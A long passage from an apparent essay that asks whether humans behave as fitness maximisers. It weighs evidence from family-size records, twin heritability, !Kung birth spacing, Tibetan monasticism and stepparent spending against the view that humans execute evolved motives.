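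Neither study is an experiment, and parents who like large families may pass that preference on to their children. This could hide a real tendency for people with many siblings to have fewer children as a result. Suppose that, because of the inherited preference alone, people have 0.2 more children for each extra sibling, which is a large effect compared with the family correlations described below. Children from a family of six would then have 0.8 more children each, on average, than children from a family of two. If both groups in fact average 1.8 children, a couple without the preference who had six could expect only 1.0 grandchild from each. They would still have six grandchildren, compared with 3.6 for a couple who had two. The bias would have to be much larger for the smaller family to produce more grandchildren.

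Results from one part of Sweden may not hold everywhere. Sweden's welfare state protects children in large families from some of the hardship they would face elsewhere, and Goodman and colleagues expect family size to affect social position more strongly in less equal countries. It is unclear whether family size would also affect the number of descendants in those countries, although the American results show no sign of this.

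### Populations in which restraint may have paid

The small-family argument is more plausible for societies in which many children died or could not marry without land. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (2008), Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern health care. They report evidence of a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those children survived to reproductive age and reproduced. With such a trade-off, each extra birth adds fewer grandchildren, but a smaller family is an evolutionary advantage only if an extra birth would reduce the total number of grandchildren.

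Kaplan and Lancaster describe a similar drawback of large families among European landowners. Once all the farmland was occupied, siblings competed for the inheritance, which offset the benefit of having more children than average. But they also suspect that, even in the distant past, inherited wealth led people to have fewer children than would have maximized their fitness. Among herders, for example, men seem to have married fewer wives than they could afford so that each child would get a larger endowment. If so, people were having fewer descendants for the sake of their families' wealth and standing long before modern contraception.

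Mortality also matters because parents who have few children may lose them all. A mother of two has a one in nine chance of losing both if each child has a one in three chance of dying young, but a one in 10,000 chance if each child's risk is 1%. Finnish mothers' risk of failing to reproduce successfully stayed low while families shrank and first births came later, according to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*. This helps explain why parents could feel safe with two children. But two is not necessarily the best number for fitness, which depends on the expected contribution to later generations, not on the chance of leaving at least one descendant.

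### Could the benefit come later still?

Lam finds it hard to believe that the descendants of small families will eventually pull ahead, though a defender could say that four generations are not enough to show it. If it was best for wealthy parents to have few children and invest heavily in them, their wealthy children and grandchildren should reach the same conclusion. But the descendants can only pull ahead if some generation has very large families to make up for the earlier restraint.

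The number of children needed to catch up with a larger family line grows quickly with each generation. If everyone in one line has two children and everyone in another has three, the first line has 8 descendants in the third generation and the second has 27, ignoring marriages between relatives. The second line will have 81 in the fourth generation, so the eight people in the first would need about ten children each to catch up. The averages in the Swedish data were far lower, at 3.2 children for the original parents, 1.7 for the people born between 1915 and 1929, and 1.8 for their own children.

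The best reply to Lam is that wealth might protect a family from a rare disaster. Suppose a famine strikes in the fourth generation, when the smaller, richer line has 16 people and the larger, poorer one has 81. If everyone in the smaller line survives and nine tenths of the larger line die, the smaller line will have 16 people left and the larger about 8. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* lists a number of models that theorists have built to test whether low fertility could be advantageous in the long run. Swedish records from a peaceful century can't rule out a benefit that appears only in disasters.

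Still, a model that relies on a future famine can't be tested against existing records. It also implies that a couple who had few children in order to have more descendants should be eager for those children to start large families early. But in Sweden, people from high-status families had their first child later, at 27.2 on average, compared with 25.8 for people from low-status families.

Parents might want many descendants but be wrong about how to get them. The fitness model allows for such mistakes, but parents whose goal is fitness should want more children once they learn of the Swedish results, at least if they can afford them. The same results give parents a reason to stop at two if they want their children to be happy, well educated and comfortable.

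### Heritability and how fast selection works

According to the other defence, most people now have fewer children than would maximise their fitness, but evolution will correct this. Bergstrom raised an early form of the idea in 1995, when he wrote that low Western birth rates may "not represent long-run equilibrium" (quoted by Tom Vogl). When couples had no reliable contraception, sexual desire was enough to produce children. Now that people can have sex without having children, the wish for a child has more effect on how many they have. If people inherit that wish, it should spread.

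Whether a trait will spread depends partly on its heritability, the share of its variation that genetic differences account for in a particular population at a particular time. Researchers often estimate heritability from twins. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If the correlation in number of children is 0.35 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins, the simplest method is to double the difference, which gives a heritability of 2 × 0.15 = 0.30. This assumes that identical twins do not influence each other more than fraternal twins do, which is doubtful for a decision as personal as having a child.

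Twin and family studies put the heritability of reproduction at 25% to 50%, according to *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness*. *Using Polygenic Scores in Social Science Research* gives "up to 50%" for both childlessness and number of children. These percentages describe differences between people, not the share of any one person's family size that is due to genes. They include the effects of any inherited trait that influences births, including infertility, attractiveness and age at marriage as well as the wish for children.

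Some biologists expect fitness to have low heritability, because selection should already have removed most of the genetic variation that affects it. *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations* relies on that expectation, whereas *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness* attributes the belief that this variation should be close to zero to a misreading of Fisher's theorem. Contraception is one reason the variation might not be close to zero. Genetic differences in how much people want children could have had little effect on births for thousands of years, then begun to affect them in the 1960s.

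Even with substantial heritability, the change would be slow. If half the couples in a population have one child and half have three, the average is two. Three quarters of the next generation then come from the larger families, so the average child comes from a family of 2.5, 0.5 above the population's average. Breeders predict the change in the next generation by multiplying this gap by the heritability. If heritability is 25%, average family size rises by 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 children. At that rate, it would take eight generations, or more than two centuries, to add one child per couple, if nothing else changed. By contrast, the share of American non-parents under 45 who want no children doubled in 21 years.

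### What the genetic variants do

Twin studies show that genes matter without identifying which ones. To find them, researchers run genome-wide association studies, which check a very large number of places in many people's DNA for variants that are more common among those with a given trait. *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection* (Mathieson and colleagues, 2023) used data on 785,604 people of European ancestry and found 43 places in the genome associated with number of children or with childlessness. An earlier analysis of 343,072 people had found only three associated with number of children, according to *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*.

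If selection were restoring a desire for children, we might hope to find variants that affect motivation. The variants Mathieson and colleagues found are linked to the timing of puberty, age at first birth, sex hormones, endometriosis and age at menopause. Most of these concern whether and when a body can reproduce. Age at first birth is partly a matter of choice, but people can have a first child early for many reasons other than wanting a large family. Variants in one gene, ARHGAP27, were associated with having more children but also with a shorter reproductive lifespan, so selection can favour a variant that shortens the reproductive years if its overall effect is to increase the number of children.

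The links with education are just as much of a problem for the argument. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small associations of many genetic variants. People with higher scores for number of children tend to have fewer years of schooling, and Goodman and colleagues note that selection for having a first child earlier is one of the most consistent findings in this field. A variant could therefore raise fertility by making people less keen on school, so that they start families sooner, without making them want more children.

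Genes probably influence the desire for children to some extent, since *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness* cites earlier research that found genetic effects on reproductive desires as well as on the ability to conceive. Association studies may have missed many of the variants involved because they need enormous samples and mostly detect common variants, as *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations* explains, and they can't detect variants that selection keeps rare. So the evidence allows for selection on the desire for children but gives no reason to think that this desire is the main trait selection is changing.

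### Will fertility recover?

Researchers have modelled what would happen if people tended to have families about as large as their parents'. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, treat the decline in fertility as the spread of new ways of life, which people pick up partly from their parents and partly from others. According to *Research trio suggest intergenerational fertility correlations could reverse low birthrates* (2014), a news report on the work, fertility is very likely to rise again after several generations if nothing interferes, but nobody knows whether societies will keep adding reasons to have small families. Because the model concerns culture, such a recovery would not require genetic change.

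Jason Collins and Lionel Page made a genetic version of the argument in 2019. The United Nations assumed in its projections that fertility in countries with small families would settle around a long-run level. Collins and Page assumed instead that children partly inherit their parents' fertility. In their projections, fertility rises because people from large families make up a growing share of each generation. The world's population therefore ends up larger than the UN projected.

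Such results depend heavily on how many people have families similar in size to their parents'. In the example below, 10% of women have three children and the rest have 1.5 on average. People marry within their own group, and all the children of small families have small families. The two halves of the table differ only in how many children of large families have large families.

| Generation | All follow their parents: share with large families | Average births per woman | Half follow their parents: share with large families | Average births per woman |
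|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 1.65 | 10% | 1.65 |
| Children | 18% | 1.77 | 9% | 1.64 |
| Grandchildren | 31% | 1.96 | 8% | 1.63 |
| Great-grandchildren | 47% | 2.21 | 8% | 1.62 |

If everyone follows their parents in family size, the population is growing again within three generations. If half of those from large families leave the large-family group, it shrinks even though its members have twice as many children as other people. The group needs to keep two thirds of its children to stay the same size.

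Family records suggest that most people do not closely follow their parents in how many children they have. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes nineteenth-century research on the British upper classes in which the correlation between mothers' and daughters' numbers of children ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. Kolk and colleagues write that the links between generations are substantial and growing, but *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France the link halved in strength between women born in the late 1920s and women born in the 1960s, after allowing for social and economic differences. In the Swedish data, people whose parents had seven or more children had hardly more children than people whose parents had one or two.

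Even if a correlation is weak, selection can raise fertility by building up small effects over many generations, as long as nothing opposes it. But forecasting that far ahead requires assumptions about contraception, work, religion and housing that nobody can make with confidence.

### Wanting children and wanting copies of one's genes

Even if the forecast is right and most people in 2300 want five children, we would learn very little about the goals of people alive now. The forecast assumes that many people today do not want large families and will leave fewer descendants for that reason. If they already had fitness as their goal, selection would not need to restore the desire for large families.

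The fitness model is supposed to predict what people do. A defender may reply that people are fitness maximisers whom selection has not yet adjusted to contraception and cities. But that reply is about where a population is heading, and how people's descendants will behave does not show what people are trying to do now.

The people of 2300 might not have fitness as their goal either. Selection could give them large families because they love babies more than we do, dislike contraception, forget to use it, find school boring or belong to a religion that treats large families as a duty. Each of these would raise births in the right circumstances without anyone wanting to spread copies of their genes.

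Even a direct desire for children differs from a desire for fitness. A father who wants to raise five children may be no more interested in donating sperm than most men, and he might happily adopt a sixth child, who would add nothing to his inclusive fitness. Selection could replace his desire with a desire for copies of one's genes only if keen donors left more descendants over many generations and their keenness were heritable. Very few births come from donated sperm or eggs, so such selection would be weak.

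People in 2300 could still behave as if they were maximising fitness, provided that their circumstances stayed stable long enough for selection to adapt their desires. But that behaviour would depend on those circumstances. If someone then invented a robot baby that satisfied the desire to nurture as well as a real baby does, birth rates could fall again, as they did when contraception separated sex from reproduction.

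## Experiments and field studies in which the fitness model predicts well

In some settings, people's existing desires lead to more descendants, and there the fitness model predicts their behaviour quite well. Its best evidence includes four studies, on enduring pain for relatives, spacing births, sending sons to monasteries and spending money on stepchildren. The results of all four could be explained either by people having fitness as their goal or by another motive, such as love of family.

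### Enduring pain for relatives

Hamilton's rule concerns help that leaves the helper worse off. Madsen and colleagues (2007), in *Kinship and altruism*, objected that earlier studies had only looked for correlations or had asked people to make hypothetical or negligible sacrifices. They therefore asked people in Britain and Zulu people in South Africa to hold a sitting position against a wall without a chair, which soon becomes painful. The longer a participant held the position, the more the researchers paid to a particular person, who might be the participant or a relative.

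In both cultures, people held the position for longer when the payment went to closer relatives, but the effect did not increase linearly with relatedness. Madsen and colleagues suggest that their measure may have been too crude to detect small differences, or that cultures differ in how people classify relatives. Zulu speakers, for example, commonly use the word for "brother" for a father's brother's son too.

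The lack of a straight line is not a serious problem for the fitness model, because the model's predictions depend on how quickly the pain grows. Someone maximising fitness should stop when the pain of one more second equals the value of the payment for that second multiplied by their relatedness to the recipient. Suppose someone would hold the position for 240 seconds for their own benefit. If the pain of each further second is proportional to the time already spent, they should hold it for 120 seconds for a sibling, 60 for a nephew and 30 for a cousin. If it is proportional to the square of that time, the figures are about 170, 120 and 85. Without knowing how the pain grows, we can predict only that people will hold the position longer for closer relatives.

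Most people would predict the same order from affection, since they tend to be fonder of their siblings than of their cousins. The small payments also make it hard to treat fitness as the goal. A little extra money for a brother and a few minutes of aching legs for the participant will not change how many children either of them has. People still accepted real pain, as we would expect if they cared about their relatives and wanted to do something for them.

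### Spacing births in the Kalahari

The !Kung, a people of the Kalahari in southern Africa, provide a test with much higher stakes. The demographer Nancy Howell found that foraging !Kung women had births about four years apart. This gap is long for women without modern contraception, and at first seems to waste fertile years. In 1978 Nicholas Blurton Jones and Richard Sibly proposed that it could be explained by what the women had to carry.

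A !Kung mother walked long distances to gather food and carried it home, along with any child too young to keep up. Children needed carrying until they were about four, so a mother who gave birth every four years seldom had more than one to carry. A mother who gave birth every two years had to carry two children as well as the food, or gather less food for more children, and either could put the children's lives at risk.

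Fitness is highest at the birth interval that leaves the most surviving children, not the one that produces the most births. The invented figures below illustrate this for a woman with twenty fertile years.

| Years between births | Births | Share of children who survive | Surviving children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 50% | 3.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 75% | 3.75 |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 3.2 |

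In 1986 Blurton Jones tested the model against !Kung women's reproductive histories. Children died more often after short intervals between births, roughly as the calculated loads implied. An interval of about four years left the most surviving children, which was close to the interval most women had. This is impressive because the prediction was made from the weight of children and food, without using data on child deaths.

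Renee Pennington and Henry Harpending reanalysed !Kung reproductive histories in 1988 and did not find the expected trade-off. Women who had more births also had more surviving children, with no sign that a moderate number was best. However, healthy women may both conceive more easily and lose fewer children, which could hide a real harm from short birth intervals. The data could also exaggerate that harm, because when a baby dies, its mother stops nursing and may conceive again sooner, so a death can cause a short interval as well as result from one.

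The model did worse among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado found that short intervals between births increased child deaths, after allowing for the early death of the previous infant and for the mother's age and weight. But the effect was much too weak to explain how far apart the births were. By their estimates, Ache women would have had more surviving children if they had given birth much more often.

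There may also be no single birth interval that is best for both mother and infant. *Interbirth intervals* (Haig, 2014) uses models of conflict within families to show that selection on an infant's genes generally favours a longer gap than selection on its mother's genes. Suppose that a delay raises an infant's chance of survival by 10 percentage points but means 0.12 fewer siblings later. The mother is related by 1/2 to each of her children, so she gains 0.10 × 1/2 = 0.05 and loses 0.12 × 1/2 = 0.06. The infant gains the full 0.10, because it carries all of its own genes, and loses only 0.06. Frequent nursing delays ovulation, so a hungry infant can lengthen the gap without its mother deciding to.

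When women did think about spacing births, their reasons concerned their bodies and the children they already had. *Inter-birth intervals* (Blurton Jones, 2016) begins with a !Kung saying that a woman who has one baby after another will always have backache, and also quotes advice to an Ache woman that she would not have enough milk for her older child. A woman who wanted to avoid backache and keep her toddler fed could have come close to the best interval without wanting as many descendants as possible. A cart and a supply of milk would have greatly weakened these reasons, but she might still have felt that she had enough children.

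### Sending a son to the monastery

Lifelong celibacy looks like an even clearer sacrifice of fitness than a long gap between births. Until recently, Amdo Tibetan families in Gansu Province, western China, who farm and herd yaks and sheep, often sent a son to the local monastery. The researchers who studied this practice write in The Conversation that up to one in seven boys became monks in the past.

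*Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (Micheletti, Ge and colleagues, 2022) used a 2017 survey of 530 households in 21 villages, whose members included 268 living monks. Among 934 men born between 1961 and 2000, those with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as those whose brothers were not monks. The advantage persisted despite a government limit of three children per family, in place since the late 1980s.

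The likely reason is that monks do not inherit from their parents, so a family with two sons, one of them a monk, has only one heir to provide for. The eldest son usually takes over the household and rarely becomes a monk. *Monks relax sibling competition over parental resources in Tibetan populations* (2022) reports that men with a monk brother were also wealthier than men whose brother was not a monk.

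Two other results fit this explanation. Men with a monk brother had about as many children as only sons did, which suggests that they benefited from having no rival rather than from a monk's prestige or connections. Women with monk brothers had no more children than other women, as we would expect if brothers compete mainly with one another. Monks' sisters-in-law had their first child at 20.9 on average, compared with 23.4 for other women, according to Micheletti and colleagues' 2023 correction.

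The number of yaks a household owned made no clear difference to how many children the men had, although wealth is supposed to explain why men with a monk for a brother have more children. The survey recorded only current wealth, so it may have missed differences that mattered when the men were looking for wives.

### Did the families gain, and who decided?

A benefit to a monk's brother does not by itself give celibacy a fitness advantage, because the monk has no children. In *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023) point out that two ordinary brothers together have twice the average number of children. If one becomes a monk and the other has 1.75 times the average, their parents have fewer grandchildren.

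Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2023) reply in *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models* that, among men with a brother, firstborns averaged 1.08 children and younger brothers only 0.45. They also found that, among firstborn men with just one younger brother, those whose brother was a monk had 1.59 times as many children as those whose brother was not.

A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the parents gain and the monk loses. The elder brother has an extra 0.59 × 1.08 = 0.64 children and the monk gives up 0.45, so the parents gain about 0.19 grandchildren. The monk's extra nieces and nephews add 0.64 × 1/4 = 0.16 to his inclusive fitness, less than the 0.45 × 1/2 = 0.23 that the children he gives up would have added.

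Even the parents' gain is doubtful. Some of the men were still in their teens when surveyed, and younger brothers had had less time to start families, so 0.45 probably understates what a monk gives up. The average of 1.08 also seems to include men who already had monk brothers, which exaggerates the benefit.

Counting grandchildren is a better test. Micheletti and colleagues originally found that men with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as men without one. But their comparison group included men with only daughters or only one son, who were unlikely to send a son to a monastery. When von Pein and colleagues asked for an analysis of men with at least two sons, the estimate was similar, at about 1.14, but far less certain, because with only 236 men the data were consistent with anything from 14% fewer grandchildren to about 50% more.

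Micheletti and colleagues emphasise that having a monk son does not appear to reduce a father's fitness. They also argue that, if the practice had reached an evolutionary equilibrium, fathers of monks should have no advantage, because families would send sons to monasteries only until the benefit disappeared. This is correct, but it makes their theory compatible with both an advantage and no difference. Only a clear loss would count against it, and the sample is too small to rule one out. The critics also could not fully check the analysis, because releasing all the variables would have made 43% of the grandfathers identifiable.

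Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026), in *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, looked for the same pattern in 352 societies. Celibacy was clearly less common in polygynous societies than monogamous ones, and probably more common where families passed down land. Monks also tended to be more common than nuns where the groom's family paid for the marriage. Many of these estimates are uncertain, and the comparison does not show that families with a monk or nun had more descendants. But it makes it more likely that celibacy is related to the cost of setting up several children.

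The monks mostly did not choose celibacy. Their parents sent them to the monastery when they were seven to ten years old. In Micheletti and colleagues' mathematical model, selection favours far fewer monks if boys decide for themselves than if their parents decide. Parents are equally related to both sons, so a son's celibacy gives them more grandchildren if his brother gains more than one child for each child the monk gives up. Leaving aside competition with other men in the group, selection would favour a boy choosing celibacy for himself only if his brother gained more than two.

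The monks are therefore only a partial success for the fitness model. Their parents may have acted roughly as it predicts, but a grown man who stays in the monastery gives up children of his own for a smaller fitness gain through his brother's children. He might stay because he fears ostracism or because he believes in what he is doing.

Tibetan parents have also given various reasons for sending a son to become a monk. Some said that they wanted religious merit, that they were too poor to support him, or that he took an interest in monks. Others said that a lama had told them to send a sick son if he recovered. Some wanted to keep their land or herds together. A couple who wanted one prosperous household and a son to pray for them would have made the same choice as a couple trying to have as many grandchildren as possible.

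*Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality*, a seven-year study of Amdo Tibetans, found that older people with a monk in the household were less likely to die during the study. Living longer would be a good reason to want a monk in the family, but it raises inclusive fitness only if the extra years help relatives survive or have children.

### What men spend on children and stepchildren

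Parents in Albuquerque had more choice about how to spend their money, and some men spent it on other men's children. *Paternal Care by Genetic Fathers and Stepfathers I* (Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster, 1999) used interviews with about 1,300 men from the same survey that linked family size to grandchildren. It grouped the men's children by whether the man was the genetic father and whether he was still with the mother.

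| | Own child, current partner | Own child, former partner | Stepchild, current partner | Stepchild, former partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended college for over a year | 61% | 43% | 39% | 13% |
| Received money from him for college, if they went | 75% | 55% | 52% | 29% |
| His annual spending, ages 0 to 17 | $2,570 | $1,888 | $1,861 | $156 |
| His annual spending, ages 18 to 24 | $4,293 | $1,535 | $1,828 | $483 |
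| Hours a week with him, ages 5 to 12 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 16.2 | Too few cases |

As the fitness model predicts, men did most for their own children by a current partner and least for stepchildren whose mother they had left. But they spent about as much on a current partner's children from earlier relationships as on their own children by a former partner, even though their relatedness is zero to the stepchildren and 1/2 to their own children. They also spent more time with these stepchildren, largely because they lived with them.

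Anderson and colleagues explain this as "relationship effort". A man who treats his partner's children well is more likely to keep her, and if they later have a child together, his generosity may increase his fitness. This explanation is reasonable for a man whose wife wants another baby, but it does not work for one paying the college fees of a stepson whose mother is past childbearing.

They acknowledge this problem and widen their definition to cover other benefits of marriage, such as sharing work, returning favours, companionship and sex. The wider definition makes the theory more believable but moves it away from fitness. If a man wants to stay with his wife for her company, and supports her children because she loves them, inclusive fitness is no longer the only goal.

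The table compares different men, who may differ in other ways. A follow-up paper, *Men's financial expenditures on children* (Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster, 2001), reports that men who had both their own children and stepchildren in their current relationships invested similarly in both. The shortfall for stepchildren in the table may therefore partly reflect which men become stepfathers. By contrast, among men with children from both current and previous relationships, the gap in investment between the two sets of children was larger than in the general comparison. Being with the mother seems to have mattered more than the fitness model would predict.

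Some of the evidence is also weak, because only 14 of the stepchildren by former partners had gone to college and the men may have exaggerated how much they did for their children. *Paternal Care by Genetic Fathers and Stepfathers II* (Anderson, Kaplan and colleagues, 1999) surveyed 340 Xhosa high school students in South Africa instead of relying on men's own reports. There too, men invested more in their genetic children and in the children of their current partners.

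Affection accounts for many of these results. In Albuquerque, men spent about 25 minutes less a week with a stepchild for each year later that the two had begun living together. Neither a man who moves in when a child is two nor one who moves in when the child is eleven is genetically related to the child, but the first has years to become attached, whereas the second may never become close.

### Where the model is useful

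Most of the behaviour in these studies involved people who knew each other well. The hardships were also ones that people have faced for a very long time, such as pain, tiredness, hungry children and competition between brothers for property. Where the researchers counted births, contraception was absent or did not remove the link between a man's prospects and the size of his family. In these conditions, someone who loves their family and wants to provide for it will often raise their inclusive fitness without trying to.

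Love can track relatedness because people rely on cues to recognise their relatives. Park, Schaller and Van Vugt, in *The Psychology of Human Kin Recognition*, describe how these cues can also mislead people about who their kin are. One plausible cue is how long two children lived in the same home. For most of human history, a child who grew up beside you was probably your brother, sister or cousin, so a tendency to care for housemates would have worked much like a tendency to care for genetic relatives. Adoption, remarriage and sperm donation break this link between sharing a home and being genetically related.

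This suggests that the fitness model should work best when people are dealing with familiar relatives, when resources affect how many children survive or marry, and when people have little control over births. For example, in a farming village where only sons inherit, an anthropologist could use the model to predict that brothers will quarrel over land more than sisters do, and would often be right.

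As with the childless chiefs on Ifaluk, researchers have to decide what to exclude before they look at the results. The Ache foraged and had no modern contraception, so they are well within the proposed range, but the birth-spacing model still failed for them. The range shows where the fitness model is worth trying first, but does not guarantee that it will work.

Researchers could also use the posture experiment to test whether fitness or affection better predicts behaviour within this range. They could recruit people who grew up with an adopted brother and have recently learned of a half-brother they have never met. Relatedness is zero for the adopted brother and 1/4 for the half-brother. If fitness is the goal, people should hold the painful position for longer when the money goes to the half-brother, provided that the two men are equally likely to use it to have children and neither will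 return the favour. If people care about those they grew up with, they should hold it for longer when the money goes to the adopted brother.

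## The first alternative: evolved motives in a changed environment

Someone who would suffer more for an adopted brother than for a half-brother he has never met is acting on affection, not relatedness. Symons, the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides explain human motivation in general this way, arguing that selection produced many separate motives, such as sexual desire, attachment to infants, concern for status and a taste for sugar, and that people act on them even when doing so no longer raises their fitness.

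Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, named the view by calling organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness maximisers. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes their sentence and uses taste as an example. If taste maximised fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients might come to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. They don't, because human taste evolved when calories were hard to get.

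### Why selection would not install fitness as the goal

Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, argue that a mind with a single desire for fitness could not work, even though such a desire might seem a better design than a collection of motives because it would never go out of date. They imagine a person whose only rule is to do whatever will produce more grandchildren by the end of life, and who must decide whether to eat fruit or faeces.

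This person cannot live two lives and compare them, so someone who eats fruit and has six grandchildren doesn't know whether the other diet would have led to eight. The grandchildren also come two generations too late to guide what the person eats. Watching other people would not help much, because illness, accidents and marriage also affect how many grandchildren they have. And people who let others try dangerous foods first would leave more descendants than those who tried them, so selection would remove the experimenters the watchers relied on.

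Suppose avoiding a certain food raises the average number of surviving children from 4 to 4.2, and the number varies between people with a standard deviation of 2.5. An observer would need to follow about 2,500 people who avoid the food and 2,500 who eat it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. No forager knew that many people, but an inherited distaste for the food would still give its carriers 5% more surviving children. In a simple model in which children take after their parents, the distaste would spread from 1% of the population to half in about 94 generations. Selection can therefore give people a useful distaste that none of them could have learned by watching its effect on fitness.

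Some decisions also leave no time for calculation. A person facing a tiger could do many things, and a rule about maximising grandchildren does not help them decide which are worth considering. Fear narrows the options to fleeing, fighting and hiding.

The best way to treat a person can also depend on the situation. It is best for a woman to avoid her brother as a sexual partner, help him when he is in need, and keep away from him when she has a contagious disease. If she had sex with him and later miscarried, she could not tell from that one event whether incest was the cause, so she would do better with a ready-made aversion.

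Selection could attach feelings to things ancestral people could perceive, such as sweetness, a crying baby or a child who had always shared their home. People cannot perceive fitness itself, and ancestral people also had no concept of genes and no direct way to perceive relatedness.

This argument is strong against a mind that has only a desire for fitness, but weaker against one that has fear, disgust and affection and also wants many descendants, since foragers could count their grandchildren without knowing anything about genes. Symons compares the bare rule to a chess program containing only the instruction "win". That program could not play, but a working program has many other instructions and still has winning as its goal.

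A better reason to doubt that selection added a desire for descendants is that such a desire might have made little difference. People who wanted sex and loved their babies usually had children anyway. The added desire could spread only if it led to even more surviving children, and it had fewer chances to do so without contraception or sperm banks.

### When the environment changes

If people act on evolved motives, their behaviour should suit past conditions better than present ones. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) describes the ancestral environment as a statistical composite of the conditions that shaped an adaptation, weighted by how common they were and how much they affected fitness. It is not a single place or period, and it differs somewhat between adaptations such as the eye and language.

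Their main example comes from kibbutzim, Israeli collective settlements that used to raise unrelated children together in small groups from infancy. As adults, these people showed little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides attribute this to a mechanism that dampens sexual interest between people who spend their earliest years in close contact. Among foragers, such people were often siblings, so the mechanism prevented incest, but in the kibbutz it ruled out suitable, unrelated partners.

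A fitness maximiser who knew the others were not relatives would have had no reason to avoid them. Still, the effect may be weaker than the early studies suggested. When the sociologists Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai later interviewed people who had grown up in kibbutzim, some remembered being attracted to members of their own group.

### Symons on counting offspring

Symons distinguishes an adaptation from behaviour that is adaptive now. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation if selection favoured it in the past, whether it helps or harms people today. Part of the dispute is about words, since some evolutionists call anything that currently helps a creature survive and reproduce an adaptation, as Schmitt and Pilcher (2004) point out in *Evaluating evidence of psychological adaptation*. But Symons also has an argument about evidence that does not depend on how "adaptation" is defined.

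He thinks counting people's children is a poor way to discover what traits evolved to do. Sometimes the count is unnecessary. For example, the structure of the eye's lens is enough to show that it evolved to focus light, however many children people with good eyesight have. The count can also be misleading. If fever helps the body fight infection, people with the highest fevers may still have the fewest children, because they are the sickest. A trait can also be associated with large families because a third factor causes both, or because the trait now has a useful effect that it did not evolve to produce. An advantage too small for researchers to detect can matter a great deal over thousands of years, and a count of living people's children leaves out everyone who died.

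His most vivid example is smoking among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. The anthropologist Robert Bailey reported in 1985 that about half of the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, both recently introduced to the forest, and that smoking was badly damaging their health. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back the same day with enough to last twelve hours. Heavy smokers passed up chances to earn large amounts of food and goods. Men who smoked tended to be poorer, and poorer men were less successful in finding wives.

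Someone who expects behaviour to be adaptive has to look for a hidden benefit in taking these drugs. Symons sees no reason to expect one, because the brain evolved without them. He thinks researchers could learn something about how the brain works from the drugs' effects on its chemistry, just as they may learn more about human appetite from the sugar, salt and fat in fast food than from a forager's diet.

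The Efe are less useful as evidence about goals, because addiction to tobacco can make even a man who wants only descendants act against that goal. Symons's remark about family size avoids this problem. He writes that people in industrial societies know couples much like themselves who have many more children, and that few choose to follow their example.

Despite his criticism, birth records are a fair test of the fitness model, because the model is a claim about what people do now. But low birth rates can't establish his own view, which needs evidence that particular motives exist and respond to particular cues.

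### The behavioural ecologists' reply

Many behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour varies with circumstances and affects reproduction, think that human behaviour is too flexible to be explained by programs that evolved for past conditions. Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that varied social systems all follow from one rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", applied in different conditions. Paul Turke, who had studied the men of Ifaluk, proposed in 1990 that consciousness evolved to deal with the new social situations that culture keeps producing. People can imagine several courses of action before choosing one, so they may behave adaptively in situations that their ancestors never met. Turke also complained that talk of an ancestral environment reduced the past to a "featureless monolith", and that nobody can observe the past directly.

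In *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms*, Alexander replied that research has to begin with behaviour. Selection changes a psychological mechanism only through the mechanism's effects on what animals do, and nobody can identify a mechanism without some idea of what it is for. He pointed out that Symons's examples all relied on earlier knowledge of behaviour. He also argued that other people were the main influence on the evolution of the human mind, so the environment has changed less since the Pleistocene than evolutionary psychologists tend to assume.

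Alexander is right that research usually has to start by measuring what people do. Nobody would have tried to explain the long gaps between !Kung births if Nancy Howell had not first measured them. He is also partly right about society, since an office worker still has rivals, friends and a reputation to protect. But contraception and sperm banks changed reproduction, and having familiar kinds of rivals does not help a man to recognise a sperm bank as a chance to have more children.

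Flexibility is weaker evidence for a general rule than Dunbar supposed. Cosmides and Tooby expect people with the same mechanisms to behave very differently because they differ in health, strength and how many siblings they can rely on. Turke's proposal is more interesting, but the ability to imagine the future helps people reach a goal and doesn't determine what the goal is. A woman can use foresight to have eight children or to have none. If conscious planning served fitness, people should plan for it best where they understand the consequences of their choices, yet most people who use contraception know very well that it prevents births.

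Alexander allows that the goals people seek may be several steps removed from reproduction. A man may want status because status once brought power, power brought wealth, and wealth paid for a family. This description of what people want is close to Symons's view. The two still disagree about how reliably such goals lead to descendants today, which is a question to be answered from birth records.

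The idea of the adaptation-executer also does not depend on Tooby and Cosmides's whole theory of the mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* distinguishes a broad field, which includes human behavioural ecology, from a narrower programme that treats the mind as a collection of evolved mechanisms. Tooby and Cosmides belong to the narrower programme and think that many of these mechanisms are highly specialised. They may be wrong about that, but a person with a few general drives and a great capacity for learning would still act on motives other than fitness.

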